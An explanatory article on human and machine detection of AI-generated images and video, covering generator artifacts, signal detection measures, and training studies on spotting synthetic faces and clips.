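# Does exposure to flawed synthetic media build lasting skepticism or brittle, cue-specific habits?

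## What it would mean to learn to spot synthetic media

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or substantially altered. The systems that make them, called generators, often leave visible errors known as artifacts, such as merged fingers or impossible reflections. People come across these errors by chance online, and teachers and researchers also use them in lessons. It is hard to establish whether either kind of exposure makes people better at telling fakes from authentic material, because people can err both by accepting fakes and by rejecting authentic material.

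In early December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District, in northwest England. Nobody reported damage, but a picture that seemed to show Lancaster's Carlisle Bridge badly broken spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. Thirty-two passenger and freight services ran late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), which called the picture a "suspected" AI image. In *Railways* (2025), a written parliamentary answer later that month, the transport minister, Hendy, called it AI-generated without qualification.

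Three months later, many people made the reverse mistake and took a real video for a fake. On March 12, 2026, while rumors of his death were circulating, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a video press conference, his first since the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. Social media users shared a still in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers, and concluded that AI had made the video. PolitiFact's *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* (Tuquero, 2026) found that his hands looked normal in the footage and that a trick of light had probably made part of his palm look like an extra finger. The fact-checking site BOOM reported that Grok, X's chatbot, nevertheless labeled the footage AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence.

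The people counting fingers had not made up their cue, meaning the feature they used to judge whether the video was real. Malformed hands are a genuine artifact of image generators. Here the cue pointed the wrong way. It is a single case, and it came in the middle of a war and a rumor, so it can't show how often a learned cue misfires or whether these viewers would have believed the video otherwise. It does show that somebody can remember a true fact about generators and still judge real footage worse for it. (Some people also call authentic evidence fake because they gain by it, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.)

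### Why generators leave errors

One of the two relevant families of image generator is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The first produces images. The second receives a mixture of those images and real photographs and scores each as real or generated. Training adjusts the first network so that its images score more like photographs, while the second gets better at telling the two apart. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that the output looks more and more realistic over many rounds. But if the second network never detects an error, training doesn't push the first to correct it, so the error can remain in the finished images. Gray and colleagues used faces from StyleGAN3, a GAN, and found one with three incisors instead of four and another with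 badly rendered hair.

A diffusion model starts from noise. During training, a program adds random speckle to photographs in varying amounts and the network learns to estimate what the program added. To make a new picture, the system begins with pure speckle and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at a time, usually with a text description steering each step, until an image remains. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly all belong to this family. They produce whole scenes as well as faces, so there is more to get wrong, and nothing in the training procedure states that a hand has five fingers or that shadows must agree with the lamp. The network picks up what tends to appear beside what. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated*, sort the resulting artifacts into five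 groups:

- anatomy, such as hands, eyes and teeth
- style, such as plastic skin or a film-still look
- function, such as objects that could not work and garbled lettering
- physics, such as inconsistent shadows, reflections or perspective
- social and historical implausibility

The two families therefore tend to fail in different places, and particular flaws fade as developers improve the tools. In their review of work on software detectors, Kamali and colleagues note that programs that have learned the artifacts of GANs frequently miss diffusion images. Human viewers might also miss fakes with unfamiliar flaws, though they might pick up something more general, such as a habit of asking whether a scene makes physical sense. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires testing viewers on fakes from an unfamiliar generator.

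### Kinds of exposure

"Exposure" to synthetic media covers at least six different experiences, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect.

People most often encounter synthetic media incidentally, scrolling past AI images that carry no label. They notice the fakes that fail and mistake the convincing ones for photographs, so a person could see thousands of synthetic images and learn what bad fakes look like but not what good ones look like. Labeled examples remove that problem, since the viewer knows which images are synthetic. Gray and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg showed one group of participants synthetic faces labeled as such. Other groups received advice about likely rendering problems, either once or with reminders.

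In practice with feedback, learners judge each image before they are told the answer. When the practice set includes authentic images, feedback can also correct a habit of calling too many things fake, which showing people only labeled fakes cannot do. When cues are taught, someone points to the error and names it. Gray and colleagues showed participants faces with captions such as "This face has a 'middle tooth'", then ran ten practice trials with feedback, then showed the captioned faces again, all in about five minutes. Many training studies combine methods in this way. This is a sensible way to teach, but researchers can't tell from a gain at the end which method produced it.

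Cue lessons also differ in how they treat authentic images. The half-hour session that Kamali and colleagues tested used 50 AI images and only seven real ones. The real images were chosen to include ordinary photographic faults, such as compression marks and uneven focus. They were meant to show the audience that a flaw alone does not prove an image is synthetic, a point that a lesson using only flawed fakes leaves out.

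A warning, which may contain no example, can be generic, telling viewers that deepfakes (the popular name for AI-made or AI-altered likenesses, especially in video) exist and that they should take care, or specific, telling them that a particular video is fake. Inoculation combines a warning with a weakened, explained example of the manipulation. Finally, a person may be fooled by a fake and find out later. Network Rail went through something close to this in December 2025. The discovery may teach the person something about images. It may equally change how far they trust the source, the platform or news in general, and a test of visual skill would not detect that change.

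### Separating skill from suspicion

If people catch a larger share of fakes after a lesson, they may have learned to see a difference they used to miss, or they may only be saying "fake" more often. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for analyzing any task in which people sort two kinds of item on uncertain evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of radiologists in the 1940s who classified the same X-rays differently, partly because they needed different amounts of evidence before calling a film positive.

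The theory assumes that each item produces some inner impression, here an impression of fakeness. Fakes produce a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap: some fakes look fine and some photographs look odd. The viewer sets a threshold and answers "fake" whenever the impression exceeds it. Two rates then describe the results. A hit is a fake that the viewer calls fake. A false alarm is a real item that the viewer calls fake. From these come two measures:

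d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

C = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, a rate of 30% gives about −0.52 and a rate of 70% gives about +0.52. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that fakes and real items produce. Zero means that the viewer can't tell them apart. A value below zero means that the viewer judges fakes to be real more often than real items. This can happen by chance or when synthetic faces look more real than photographs of real people, a finding known as AI hyperrealism. The criterion, C, is the position of the threshold. A positive value means that the viewer generally leans towards "real", and a negative value means that the viewer leans towards "fake".

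A made-up example shows why both measures are necessary. A viewer looks at 100 fakes and 100 real images and labels 30 of each as fake. After a lesson, the viewer labels 50 of each as fake. Detection of fakes has risen by 20 points, which would make the lesson look successful if it were the only number reported. But the viewer also labels 20 more real images as fake. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds apart, was zero before the lesson and is still zero. The lesson only made the viewer more suspicious. The table adds two other outcomes that the same viewer might have reached.

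| | Fakes called fake | Real images called fake | Correct overall | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 0 | +0.52 |
| More suspicion, no skill | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| More skill, real images unharmed | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60% | 0.52 | +0.26 |
| More skill and more suspicion | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |

The viewers in the last two rows have the same sensitivity and overall accuracy, but they would respond very differently to a news photograph. The viewer in the second row wrongly rejects half of all authentic images, so a criterion of zero, which means leaning towards neither "real" nor "fake", is not necessarily an improvement on the original lean towards "real".

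Overall accuracy can mislead too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two imaginary people in a memory test. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the other 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The first scores 84% correct and the second 74% because they set different thresholds, although d′ is about 2 for both.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is free of bias only if the impressions from both kinds of item follow bell curves of equal width, and this can't be checked in a task with just two answers. So when a lesson moves the criterion a long way, a small change in d′ should be interpreted with some caution. Rates of 0% and 100% are also a problem because z has no finite value there. The usual fix is to adjust them slightly, for example by counting 25 hits out of 25 as 24.5, but in a test with very few images this can change the result considerably.

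### Four tests of a lasting skill

For people to have acquired a durable skill from flawed examples, four things would have to be true.

People have learned to spot synthetic media only if their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell fake media from real, has risen. A higher hit rate alone is not enough, for the reasons above, and an experiment that shows people only fakes can't measure sensitivity.

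The gain has to last beyond the lesson. Most lessons end with a test in the same sitting, when the examples are still fresh. Kamali and colleagues, for instance, tested their participants directly after the session and state that they did not measure long-term retention. A test of lasting learning should measure how much of the gain remains after days or weeks, preferably using images that the participants have not seen before.

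The ability to spot synthetic media has to transfer to generators that were not used in the lesson. This transfer distinguishes a general skill from a memorized list of flaws, and a retention test alone can miss the difference. Somebody who learns to count fingers may remember the rule perfectly for years, but if newer systems draw hands correctly, a delayed test on old images will show excellent retention of a rule that no longer works. "Brittle" is a fair word for this kind of gain because it is real but depends on the flaws of current generators.

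Judgments of real items must not get worse. This needs a separate test because sensitivity and false alarms can rise together, as the bottom row of the table shows. Experiments tend to use about as many fakes as real images, which obscures how much false alarms could matter where fakes are rarer. In a feed of 1,000 images, 10 of them synthetic, the viewer in the table would catch 3 fakes and wrongly doubt 297 real images before the lesson. With more skill and more suspicion, the same viewer would catch 7 fakes and wrongly doubt 495 real images. These proportions are invented, and whether catching 4 more fakes is worth doubting 198 more real images depends on how much harm a missed fake would do.

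### Two meanings of skepticism

Lasting skepticism could be good or bad, depending on what "skepticism" means. It can mean a calibrated habit of checking, in which doubt follows the evidence and the stakes. Network Rail's response in Lancaster is a reasonable example, even though the picture did stop the trains. By Hendy's account, the company treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Its procedure in such cases is to caution or halt trains and send staff to look. Meanwhile, others compare the report with information from drivers, cameras and structural monitoring systems, so nobody had to judge from the picture alone whether the bridge was standing.

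The other meaning is blanket disbelief. After the press conference, Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands to show five fingers on each, and then another of himself outdoors. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, describes how some viewers moved on to new objections. They said that the coffee should have spilled, that a ring had vanished, and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Researchers who examined the screen read the date as 2026. If viewers replace each answered doubt with a new one, no authentic footage can convince them. Tuquero's own method was closer to Network Rail's, and included matching the beams and shelves behind Netanyahu with those in a September 2025 video of the same café.

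In signal detection terms, blanket disbelief is a criterion set strongly toward answering "fake," and experiments can measure it. Calibrated checking is harder to measure because a typical experiment shows an image by itself and asks for a verdict. This tests what people can tell by looking, whereas the checks in Lancaster and at the café relied on information from outside the picture. Someone who is bad at spotting artifacts but has good checking habits could score badly in the laboratory and rarely be fooled in practice. Checking also takes time that most people don't have for every image. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting," the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), and even Network Rail, which had staff and cameras available, needed an hour and a half to check one bridge.

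## How visible flaws disappear as generators improve

Looking for errors in a picture is much quicker than checking the picture against other evidence, so public advice about synthetic media has often been a list of errors to look for. Some of these errors vanished within months because someone set out to remove them, while others have faded slowly over several generations of tools.

### Blinking

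In early 2018 DeepFake, a program that swaps one person's face for another's in a video, became publicly available. That June, Li, Chang and Lyu pointed out in *In Ictu Oculi* that people in DeepFake videos hardly blinked. The program learned faces from photographs, very few of which showed closed eyes. The researchers estimated that an ordinary photograph has about a 7.5% chance of catching someone mid-blink, and people tend not to publish the ones that do. Using an automatic blink counter, they found 34.1 blinks a minute in 49 real videos, mostly interviews and presentations, and 3.4 in 49 corresponding fakes.

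The University at Albany (2018) publicized the finding on June 20. Lyu already expected the cue to stop working, and explained in *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye* that forgers could add blinking by training on video or on photographs of closed eyes. Schneier (2018), in *Detecting Fake Videos*, quotes a press account that a few weeks after the team put a draft online, it received anonymous emails linking to YouTube fakes that blinked more normally. The cue had never worked on every system, since Gizmodo noted that Deep Video Portraits could already reproduce blinking. In June 2019, Lyu wrote in The Conversation that the latest deepfakes had adapted.

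In April 2023, after the flaw had disappeared, a National Geographic article that quoted Lyu on other points still told readers that people in deepfake videos rarely blink. A reader who learned that rule and then saw a deepfake of someone blinking would have had a reason to trust it.

Forgers seem to have restored blinking on purpose, but a cue can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. A human pulse slightly changes the color of the face, and some detection programs looked for this signal on the assumption that deepfakes lacked it. When Peter Eisert and his colleagues tested recent deepfakes, their program often found a realistic heartbeat that nobody had deliberately added. Eisert told BBC Science Focus that the heartbeat can carry over from the video of a real person used to drive the fake.

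### Earrings, backgrounds and droplets

In *How to recognize fake AI-generated images*, published on December 5, 2018, the artist Kyle McDonald traced several errors in GAN faces to how the networks learned. The training photographs were all centered on the face, so eyes and ears varied little in position, while the background could contain anything. The networks therefore produced good faces in front of vague textures. Earrings didn't match because GANs had difficulty coordinating distant parts of an image. Lettering came out as nonsense partly because the networks were trained on both each photograph and its mirror image, in which any writing was reversed.

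Eight days later McDonald added an update, because the researchers behind the GAN in his examples had published its successor, StyleGAN. He still found mismatched ears, odd teeth and messy hair, but he had to look more closely to find some of them.

StyleGAN also had a new flaw, shiny blobs that looked like water drops. *Learn to spot fake faces at a glance*, a page on the website Which Face Is Real?, described them as a "dead giveaway" and warned that future systems probably wouldn't have them. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (December 2019) traced the blobs to a single step in the network. StyleGAN builds a picture from feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where and how strongly features appear. One step rescaled each map separately to a standard average and spread, which could erase information about how strong one map was compared with another. The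 researchers hypothesized that the network had learned to get around this by producing a small, very intense spike, which dominated the map's average and so let the network control the level of everything else in the map. The spike appeared in the picture as a blob. When the researchers removed the rescaling step, the blobs disappeared completely.

Flaws in earrings and teeth did not disappear so cleanly. Scientific American described a later experiment with StyleGAN2 faces in which researchers still advised participants to look for mismatched earrings and blurred teeth. StyleGAN3 produced the face with three incisors that Gray and colleagues found. Kamali and colleagues also note that in one set of test faces, the StyleGAN3 images had more easily detectable artifacts than images from the older StyleGAN2.

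Even people who expected detection cues to stop working overestimated how long they would last. When the website Which Face Is Real? opened in February 2019, StyleGAN could not make two pictures of the same invented person, so anyone suspicious of a dating profile could ask for a second photograph. The site's creators thought this test would last "at least a year or two". Three months later, researchers at Samsung showed a system that could animate a face from a single picture.

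### Fingers and lettering

Diffusion systems became known for errors in hands. In January 2023, somebody posted Midjourney pictures of people at a party. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact found them extremely convincing except for the extra fingers, some of which floated in mid-air (*How to spot AI-generated images*). That April, Borji's *Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes* (2023) reviewed failures that researchers and social media users had collected. By June, checking hands, teeth and accessories was standard advice, as in MPR News' *AI-generated images are everywhere. Here's how to spot them* (2023).

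Lyu told National Geographic that image programs can't distinguish the details that matter from those that don't. A hand with six fingers differs from a hand with five in relatively few pixels, and so does a shop sign with one malformed letter from a correct sign. People notice these flaws at once, but the flaws add little to the average error that training reduces.

The improvement in hands and lettering is harder to explain than the removal of the droplets, which had one cause and one repair. Hands seem to have improved gradually as developers used larger models and better training data, but the companies behind the most popular systems publish few details. This also makes it hard to say when the cue stops being useful. A badly drawn hand is still possible in 2026, but much less likely than in early 2023.

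### Video in 2025 and 2026

The face-swap programs of the 2010s generated a flat picture of a face, then rotated and stretched it to fit the head in the video. This could leave blurred borders and unnaturally smooth skin, and small differences between frames caused flicker. The flicker and the warping around the eyes and jaw, once reliable evidence of a fake, have since disappeared. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, credits this change to models designed for consistency over time. These models separate information about who a person is from information about how the person moves, which keeps the face stable while it turns or talks.

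The remaining flaws are harder to name. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events, then had nine video generators produce 16,056 fakes from each clip's first frame and a written description. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of their detectors, caught fewer of the fakes that stayed faithful to the people, objects and background in the first frame. A rise in fidelity from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a fall of 14.4 percentage points in the share it caught. Clips with a lot of movement gave it more evidence of fakery than nearly still ones. The current weaknesses may therefore lie in motion and in gradual drift from the first frame, though these are correlations in one model's verdicts, and human viewers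 may notice other things.

Written guides continue to appear. *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery* (Stanusch, 2025) covers artifacts in both images and video. Stanusch labels it "version 1", which is sensible because such guides need updating as generators improve.

### Which kinds of flaw might last

The histories above give some reason to expect the five groups of artifacts defined by Kamali and colleagues to disappear at different rates, although they did not design the groups as a forecast.

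Stylistic cues are probably the least durable. Plastic skin, excessive detail and the look of a film still are largely a system's defaults, and a user can often change them by rewording the request. They were never strong evidence that an image was synthetic, because photographers also retouch skin and light people dramatically.

The facts of anatomy and function don't change. Hands will still have five fingers, and bicycles will still need chains. But generators get these facts wrong less and less often, so even a viewer who knows them perfectly has fewer errors to find. Garbled lettering belongs in this category too, and it can have several causes. Mirrored training photographs can explain some of the nonsense writing in GAN faces, but removing that cause would not by itself make another system spell correctly.

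Errors of physics may last longer. A shadow has to match both the light source and the object casting it, which may be far apart in the image, and earlier generators produced mismatched earrings because they had trouble coordinating distant parts. But viewers also have to compare those distant parts to notice the error. If wrong shadows survive in new generators because they are subtle, most people scrolling past will miss them.

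Social and historical implausibility depends least on the generator, since much of it comes from what the user asked for. In March 2023, Midjourney pictures of world leaders spread widely, including one of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket. The pictures had distorted hands and shadows that didn't match the objects casting them. A later system could correct those flaws, but the pope's coat would be just as unlikely. This cue only helps viewers who know how popes usually dress, and it can mislead them because unlikely things do happen. It is also missing when a forger chooses a plausible event, such as a bridge damaged in an earthquake.

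### How well people do now

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 for *Sure Enough to Share?*, using silent clips of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes. Each person watched nine real clips and nine AI clips made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and the researchers had screened the AI clips for realism. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.66. The criterion was almost exactly zero, which means people favoured neither answer, so they must have mistaken more than a third of the real clips for AI.

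Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%, but luck rather than skill could explain most of this variation. With only 18 clips, the scores of equally skilled people would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 14.

Liang and colleagues had 20 reviewers judge whether their crisis videos were real or generated, without knowing the source. Each video received three judgments, and reviewers could answer "uncertain". On average, they identified 60.3% of the fakes as generated, but the rate varied greatly between generators.

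| Source of the clip | Judged generated | Judged real |
|---|---|---|
| OmniWeaving (open-source) | 75.8% | 19.5% |
| Wan2.2 (open-source) | 67.5% | 27.0% |
| Hailuo (closed) | 63.0% | 31.8% |
| Runway (closed) | 59.7% | 34.8% |
| Kling (closed) | 45.1% | 47.7% |
| Seedance 2.0 (closed) | 40.7% | 51.9% |
| Real footage | 22.8% | 71.9% |

If "uncertain" counts as a failure to call the clip fake, these rates give a d′ of roughly 1.4 for OmniWeaving and 0.5 for Seedance 2.0. The same reviewers, using the same habits, were nearly three times as sensitive to one current generator as to the other. All 20 did better on the open-source systems than on the closed ones. They made more than 2,000 judgments each on average, so they were not typical viewers. The test was hard because the clips were silent and began with a real photograph, but it was also realistic, since a forger can easily start from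 a genuine news picture.

People still distinguish real videos from fake ones better than chance, even with recent systems, though only slightly for the best of them. Participants in both experiments also knew that some of the videos were fake. These results don't quite support Lyu's January 2026 claim that synthetic media had become "indistinguishable from authentic recordings for ordinary people". The available baseline for still images is older. In 2024, Kamali and colleagues tested intelligence analysts on pictures from that period's diffusion systems. Before any training, the analysts got 72% right with unlimited time to inspect the pictures.

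### Machine detectors and unfamiliar generators

Software offers a more controlled way to study transfer, because researchers know exactly which fakes a detector was trained on. In *IRIS-GAN*, Martinez Trenchs and Sanz (2026) trained a detector on real faces and on fakes from GANs up to StyleGAN2. It reached 99% accuracy on new images from the same sources, but detected 54% of the fakes from StyleGAN3, which was not in its training data.

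The researchers also trained a detector in stages, starting with the older GAN and keeping some of its images when they added the newer one. It caught about 83% of the StyleGAN3 faces, but its accuracy on familiar sources fell to about 89%. A final detector, trained on all five GANs in the study, caught at least 99.3% of the fakes from each. However, it classified essentially all the faces from diffusion systems, including Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3, as real.

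In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors are limited more by the narrow range of their training images than by the number. Developers usually collect fakes made with default settings. These cover a small part of what even one generator can produce, and the detector learns the peculiarities of that part. When Cao and colleagues steered a generator towards images that their detector mistook for real, and trained the detector on those, its average accuracy across seven image collections rose by 14.6 percentage points.

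The StyleGAN3 result is mainly a reason to test human learners on unfamiliar generators. The staged result also suggests that training people on examples from several generators might teach them something more general than training them on one, though perhaps they would do somewhat worse on the familiar generators.

Neither result shows that people fail in the same way. Detectors often rely on statistical traces in the pixels that people can't see, and they are trained on thousands of images without any concept of what a hand is for. People already have a lifetime's knowledge of hands when they learn to spot fakes. Liang and colleagues compared people and detectors directly by testing detectors on 633 fakes that five out of five reviewers had called real. Gemini's accuracy, averaged over real and fake clips, fell from 61.2% on a comparable mix of videos to 54.7%, so some of the clips that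 fooled the reviewers were also hard for Gemini. The average score of seven conventional detectors fell only from 49.5% to 47.5%, on a scale where 50% is guessing. This comparison is less informative because those detectors already scored so low that they had little room to get worse.

### Whether an expired cue is still useful

One objection to teaching people to spot flaws is that anyone who means to deceive will not post flawed pictures. Amy Dawel, a psychologist who trains people on overall qualities of AI faces instead of particular errors, gave this reason for her approach in Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*. Finding a convincing fake to post seems to take little effort. In the study by Liang and colleagues, 633 clips fooled all five reviewers, about one in 25 of the fakes they judged. Someone who generates a few dozen clips and keeps the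 best can expect to have one of that quality, and with Kling or Seedance 2.0 it should take fewer attempts.

But plenty of people who post fakes are not careful. Some want a joke or attention, and some use whatever is free. Anyone who has downloaded an open-source model can keep using it long after better ones exist, and the reviewers' results show that current open-source video is still considerably easier to recognize. A viewer who knows last year's flaws will catch some of these fakes. We can't tell how many without a good estimate of the share of circulating fakes made with old tools, and that share may be shrinking. Lyu points out that consumer products such as Sora 2 and Veo 3 now let anyone make polished video from a short description, so a careless person with a new tool may produce a cleaner fake than a careful one could a few years ago.

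The old cues can still help identify a fake, but they can't confirm that a picture is real. Which Face Is Real? told visitors that they could be fairly confident in a picture with matching earrings, symmetrical glasses and readable text in the background. That was reasonable advice in 2019, but it is bad advice now. Full Fact avoided this mistake in its advice about hands, warning that normal fingers don't prove a picture is genuine and that malformed ones would become rarer.

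Even a plainly visible flaw becomes weaker evidence of fakery as generators produce it less often. Suppose that 20 in 100 AI pictures have a hand that looks wrong, and that 1 in 100 real photographs do too, because of an odd angle or the lighting. If the two kinds of picture are equally common, a picture with a wrong-looking hand is 20 times as likely to be fake as real. If generators improve until only 2 in 100 AI pictures have the flaw, and the rate in real photographs stays the same, such a picture is only twice as likely to be fake as real. For someone who rejects every picture with a wrong-looking hand, one in three of the rejected pictures would then be real.

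## Five minutes of training on faulty AI faces

Visible flaws in AI images are becoming rarer, but learning about them might still help people spot those that remain. In November 2025, Gray and colleagues reported that five minutes of training on these flaws raised the share of synthetic faces that ordinary people caught from 31% to 51%. Of two earlier teams that tried similar training, one found a gain of about ten percentage points and the other found no clear gain.

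### Earlier lessons on StyleGAN2 faces

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 people to judge whether faces, shown one at a time, were real or synthetic. The faces came from a set of 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 real ones, matched for age, race, gender and overall appearance. People got 48.2% right, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers then gave 219 new people a short tutorial on common artifacts and told them after every face whether they had answered correctly. This group got 59.0% right.

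Greater suspicion can't explain the 59% score, because half of the faces were real and suspicion alone would have left accuracy near 50%. If the trained group had no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", that score corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.46.

The cause of the gain is less clear. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, objected that Nightingale and Farid had not assigned people to the two groups at random and had introduced the tutorial and the feedback at the same time. They also noticed that Nightingale and Farid had left out synthetic faces with obvious artifacts, so the tutorial may have taught people to look for errors that the test no longer contained. Because the feedback continued to the last face, nobody knows how well the group would have done without it.

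In their own experiment, published in 2023, Bray and colleagues randomly assigned 280 people to four groups. One group looked at 20 StyleGAN2 faces labeled as fakes. Another read advice on ten telltale features, such as mismatched earrings and distorted background text, each illustrated with two fakes. A third group read the same advice and also saw the names of the features under every test face. The control group ranked greeting and thank-you messages instead. Everyone then judged 20 faces drawn at random from a pool of 50 real and 50 synthetic ones. The researchers had not removed any flawed fakes from this pool.

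| Group | Fakes called fake | Real faces called fake | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 52% | 32% | 60% |
| Labeled examples | 62% | 40% | 61% |
| Written advice | 62% | 34% | 64% |
| Written advice with reminders | 69% | 40% | 64% |

All three lessons raised the share of fakes that people caught, and all three made people reject more real faces. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance. The averages in the table give a d′ of roughly 0.52 with no lesson, 0.55 after labeled examples, 0.72 after written advice and 0.76 with reminders. So the labeled examples seem to have taught people almost nothing except suspicion. The written advice may have taught them a little, since Bray and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a moderate effect and could easily have missed a small one. (When Gray and colleagues summarize this experiment, they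 set about 60% accuracy after the lessons against 51% in the control group. But 51% is the control group's score on fakes alone, and its overall accuracy was about 60% too.)

Participants also explained each answer, and those who had read the advice cited the listed features more often, including when they called a real face fake. The most common reason was accessories that made no sense, and people who gave it were wrong almost as often as they were right. Strange clothing fabric and mismatched earrings came up less often but usually went with a correct answer. Participants were fairly confident throughout, averaging 6.8 on a nine-point scale, but the more confident ones were no more accurate than the rest.

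### The participants and the test

Gray and colleagues tested 664 people online with faces from the newer StyleGAN3. Half saw one face at a time and had up to ten seconds to answer "real" or "not real". The other half saw a real face and a synthetic one side by side. The test used 80 real and 80 synthetic faces. None had a hat, glasses or a hand in front of the face, so people could not rely on cues like badly drawn glasses.

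The five-minute lesson combined captioned examples with practice. The examples were six synthetic faces with visible errors, none of which appeared in the test.

Of the 664 participants, 283 were super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at remembering faces and at telling whether two photographs show the same person. They had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more tests of these abilities. The ordinary viewers came partly from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and partly from the volunteer database that supplied the super-recognizers. Only the Prolific participants and the super-recognizers took the lesson. The researchers recruited new people for it, so nobody took the test both before and after training.

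### Results with one face at a time

| Group | Fakes called fake | Real faces called fake (approximate) | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.489 | 0.342 |
| Ordinary viewers, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.066 | −0.004 |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.024 | 0.317 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 36% | 0.738 | −0.023 |

The rates for real faces are calculated from the group means for d′ and the criterion (C), using z(false alarms) = −C − d′/2. For untrained ordinary viewers, this gives −0.342 + 0.245, or about −0.10, which corresponds to a rate of 46%. Averages of individual scores don't convert exactly, but the results are close to the rates in Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*, which gave 46% and 49% for ordinary viewers and 39% and 37% for super-recognizers.

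Before training, ordinary viewers called real faces fake more often than they called fakes fake, so they scored below chance. The lesson removed this effect, known as AI hyperrealism, but trained ordinary viewers called about half of each kind of face fake. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two kinds apart, was not reliably different from zero. Judging by the spread of individual scores, the true average probably lies between −0.19 and 0.05, so any skill is likely to be very slight.

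Trained ordinary viewers also answered "not real" more often, for about half of all the faces compared with just under 40% in the untrained group. C fell from a clear lean towards "real" to almost exactly zero. The 20-point rise in hits therefore reflects both a change in how the fakes looked to people and a greater willingness to call faces fake.

The size of each part depends on what one holds constant. C measures how far a viewer's threshold is from the midpoint between the average impressions of real and fake faces. If fakes start to look less real, that midpoint moves, and C falls even if the viewer is no more willing to reject a real face. The group means imply that the change in sensitivity would have raised hits by 7 or 8 points if C had stayed the same, and by about 16 points if the false-alarm rate had. The second figure seems the better guide to what happened, since false alarms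 rose only slightly, but the comparison is between different people, and nobody measured how any one person's threshold moved.

News coverage mostly gave the hit rates, which count only the AI faces. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* called them "accuracy", as Gray and colleagues sometimes do. When real faces are counted too, ordinary viewers went from about 42% correct to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. A reader who saw only the 51% hit rate might not realize this.

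The super-recognizers' improvement was more useful because they caught 23 percentage points more of the fakes while rejecting about as many real faces as before. Their sensitivity ended clearly above chance, but they still missed more than a third of the fakes and rejected more than a third of the real faces.

### Results with two faces side by side

In the side-by-side experiment, the two faces appeared to be of the same gender and ethnicity, and participants had to pick the one that was "not real". Everyone had to choose exactly one face, so becoming more suspicious could not raise anyone's score. Favoring the left or right face would not help either, because the program placed the fake at random.

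Untrained ordinary viewers picked the fake 42% of the time and trained ones 48%, which is not reliably different from guessing. Super-recognizers picked it 54% of the time without training and 64% with it. Across both groups, training improved the ability to pick out the fake by more than chance would explain. Sensitivity rose by about 0.2 for ordinary viewers and 0.4 for super-recognizers, less than the gains of about 0.4 and 0.7 when they saw one face at a time. The gains may have been smaller because the lesson also showed practice faces one at a time.

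Gray and colleagues also checked whether the training helped with most of the fakes or only with a few that had obvious errors. With single faces, it raised detection by more than ten percentage points for 55 of the 80 fakes among super-recognizers and for 47 among ordinary viewers. The researchers concluded that the benefit was widespread, but a greater readiness to answer "not real" would also raise the hit rate for nearly every fake. That readiness doesn't matter in the side-by-side test. There, detection rose by more than ten points for 40 fakes among super-recognizers and 30 among ordinary viewers, while 20 and 28 fakes, respectively, became harder to pick out. Each comparison depends on only about 60 answers per group, so luck probably accounts for many of the individual rises and falls. Still, the benefit looks patchier than in the single-face test.

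### Slower looking and other cues

Trained people took longer to answer. When shown single faces, ordinary viewers took an average of 3.0 seconds with training and 1.6 without, while super-recognizers took 4.3 and 2.2. Gray told Live Science that a key message for anyone judging a face was to slow down and inspect the features.

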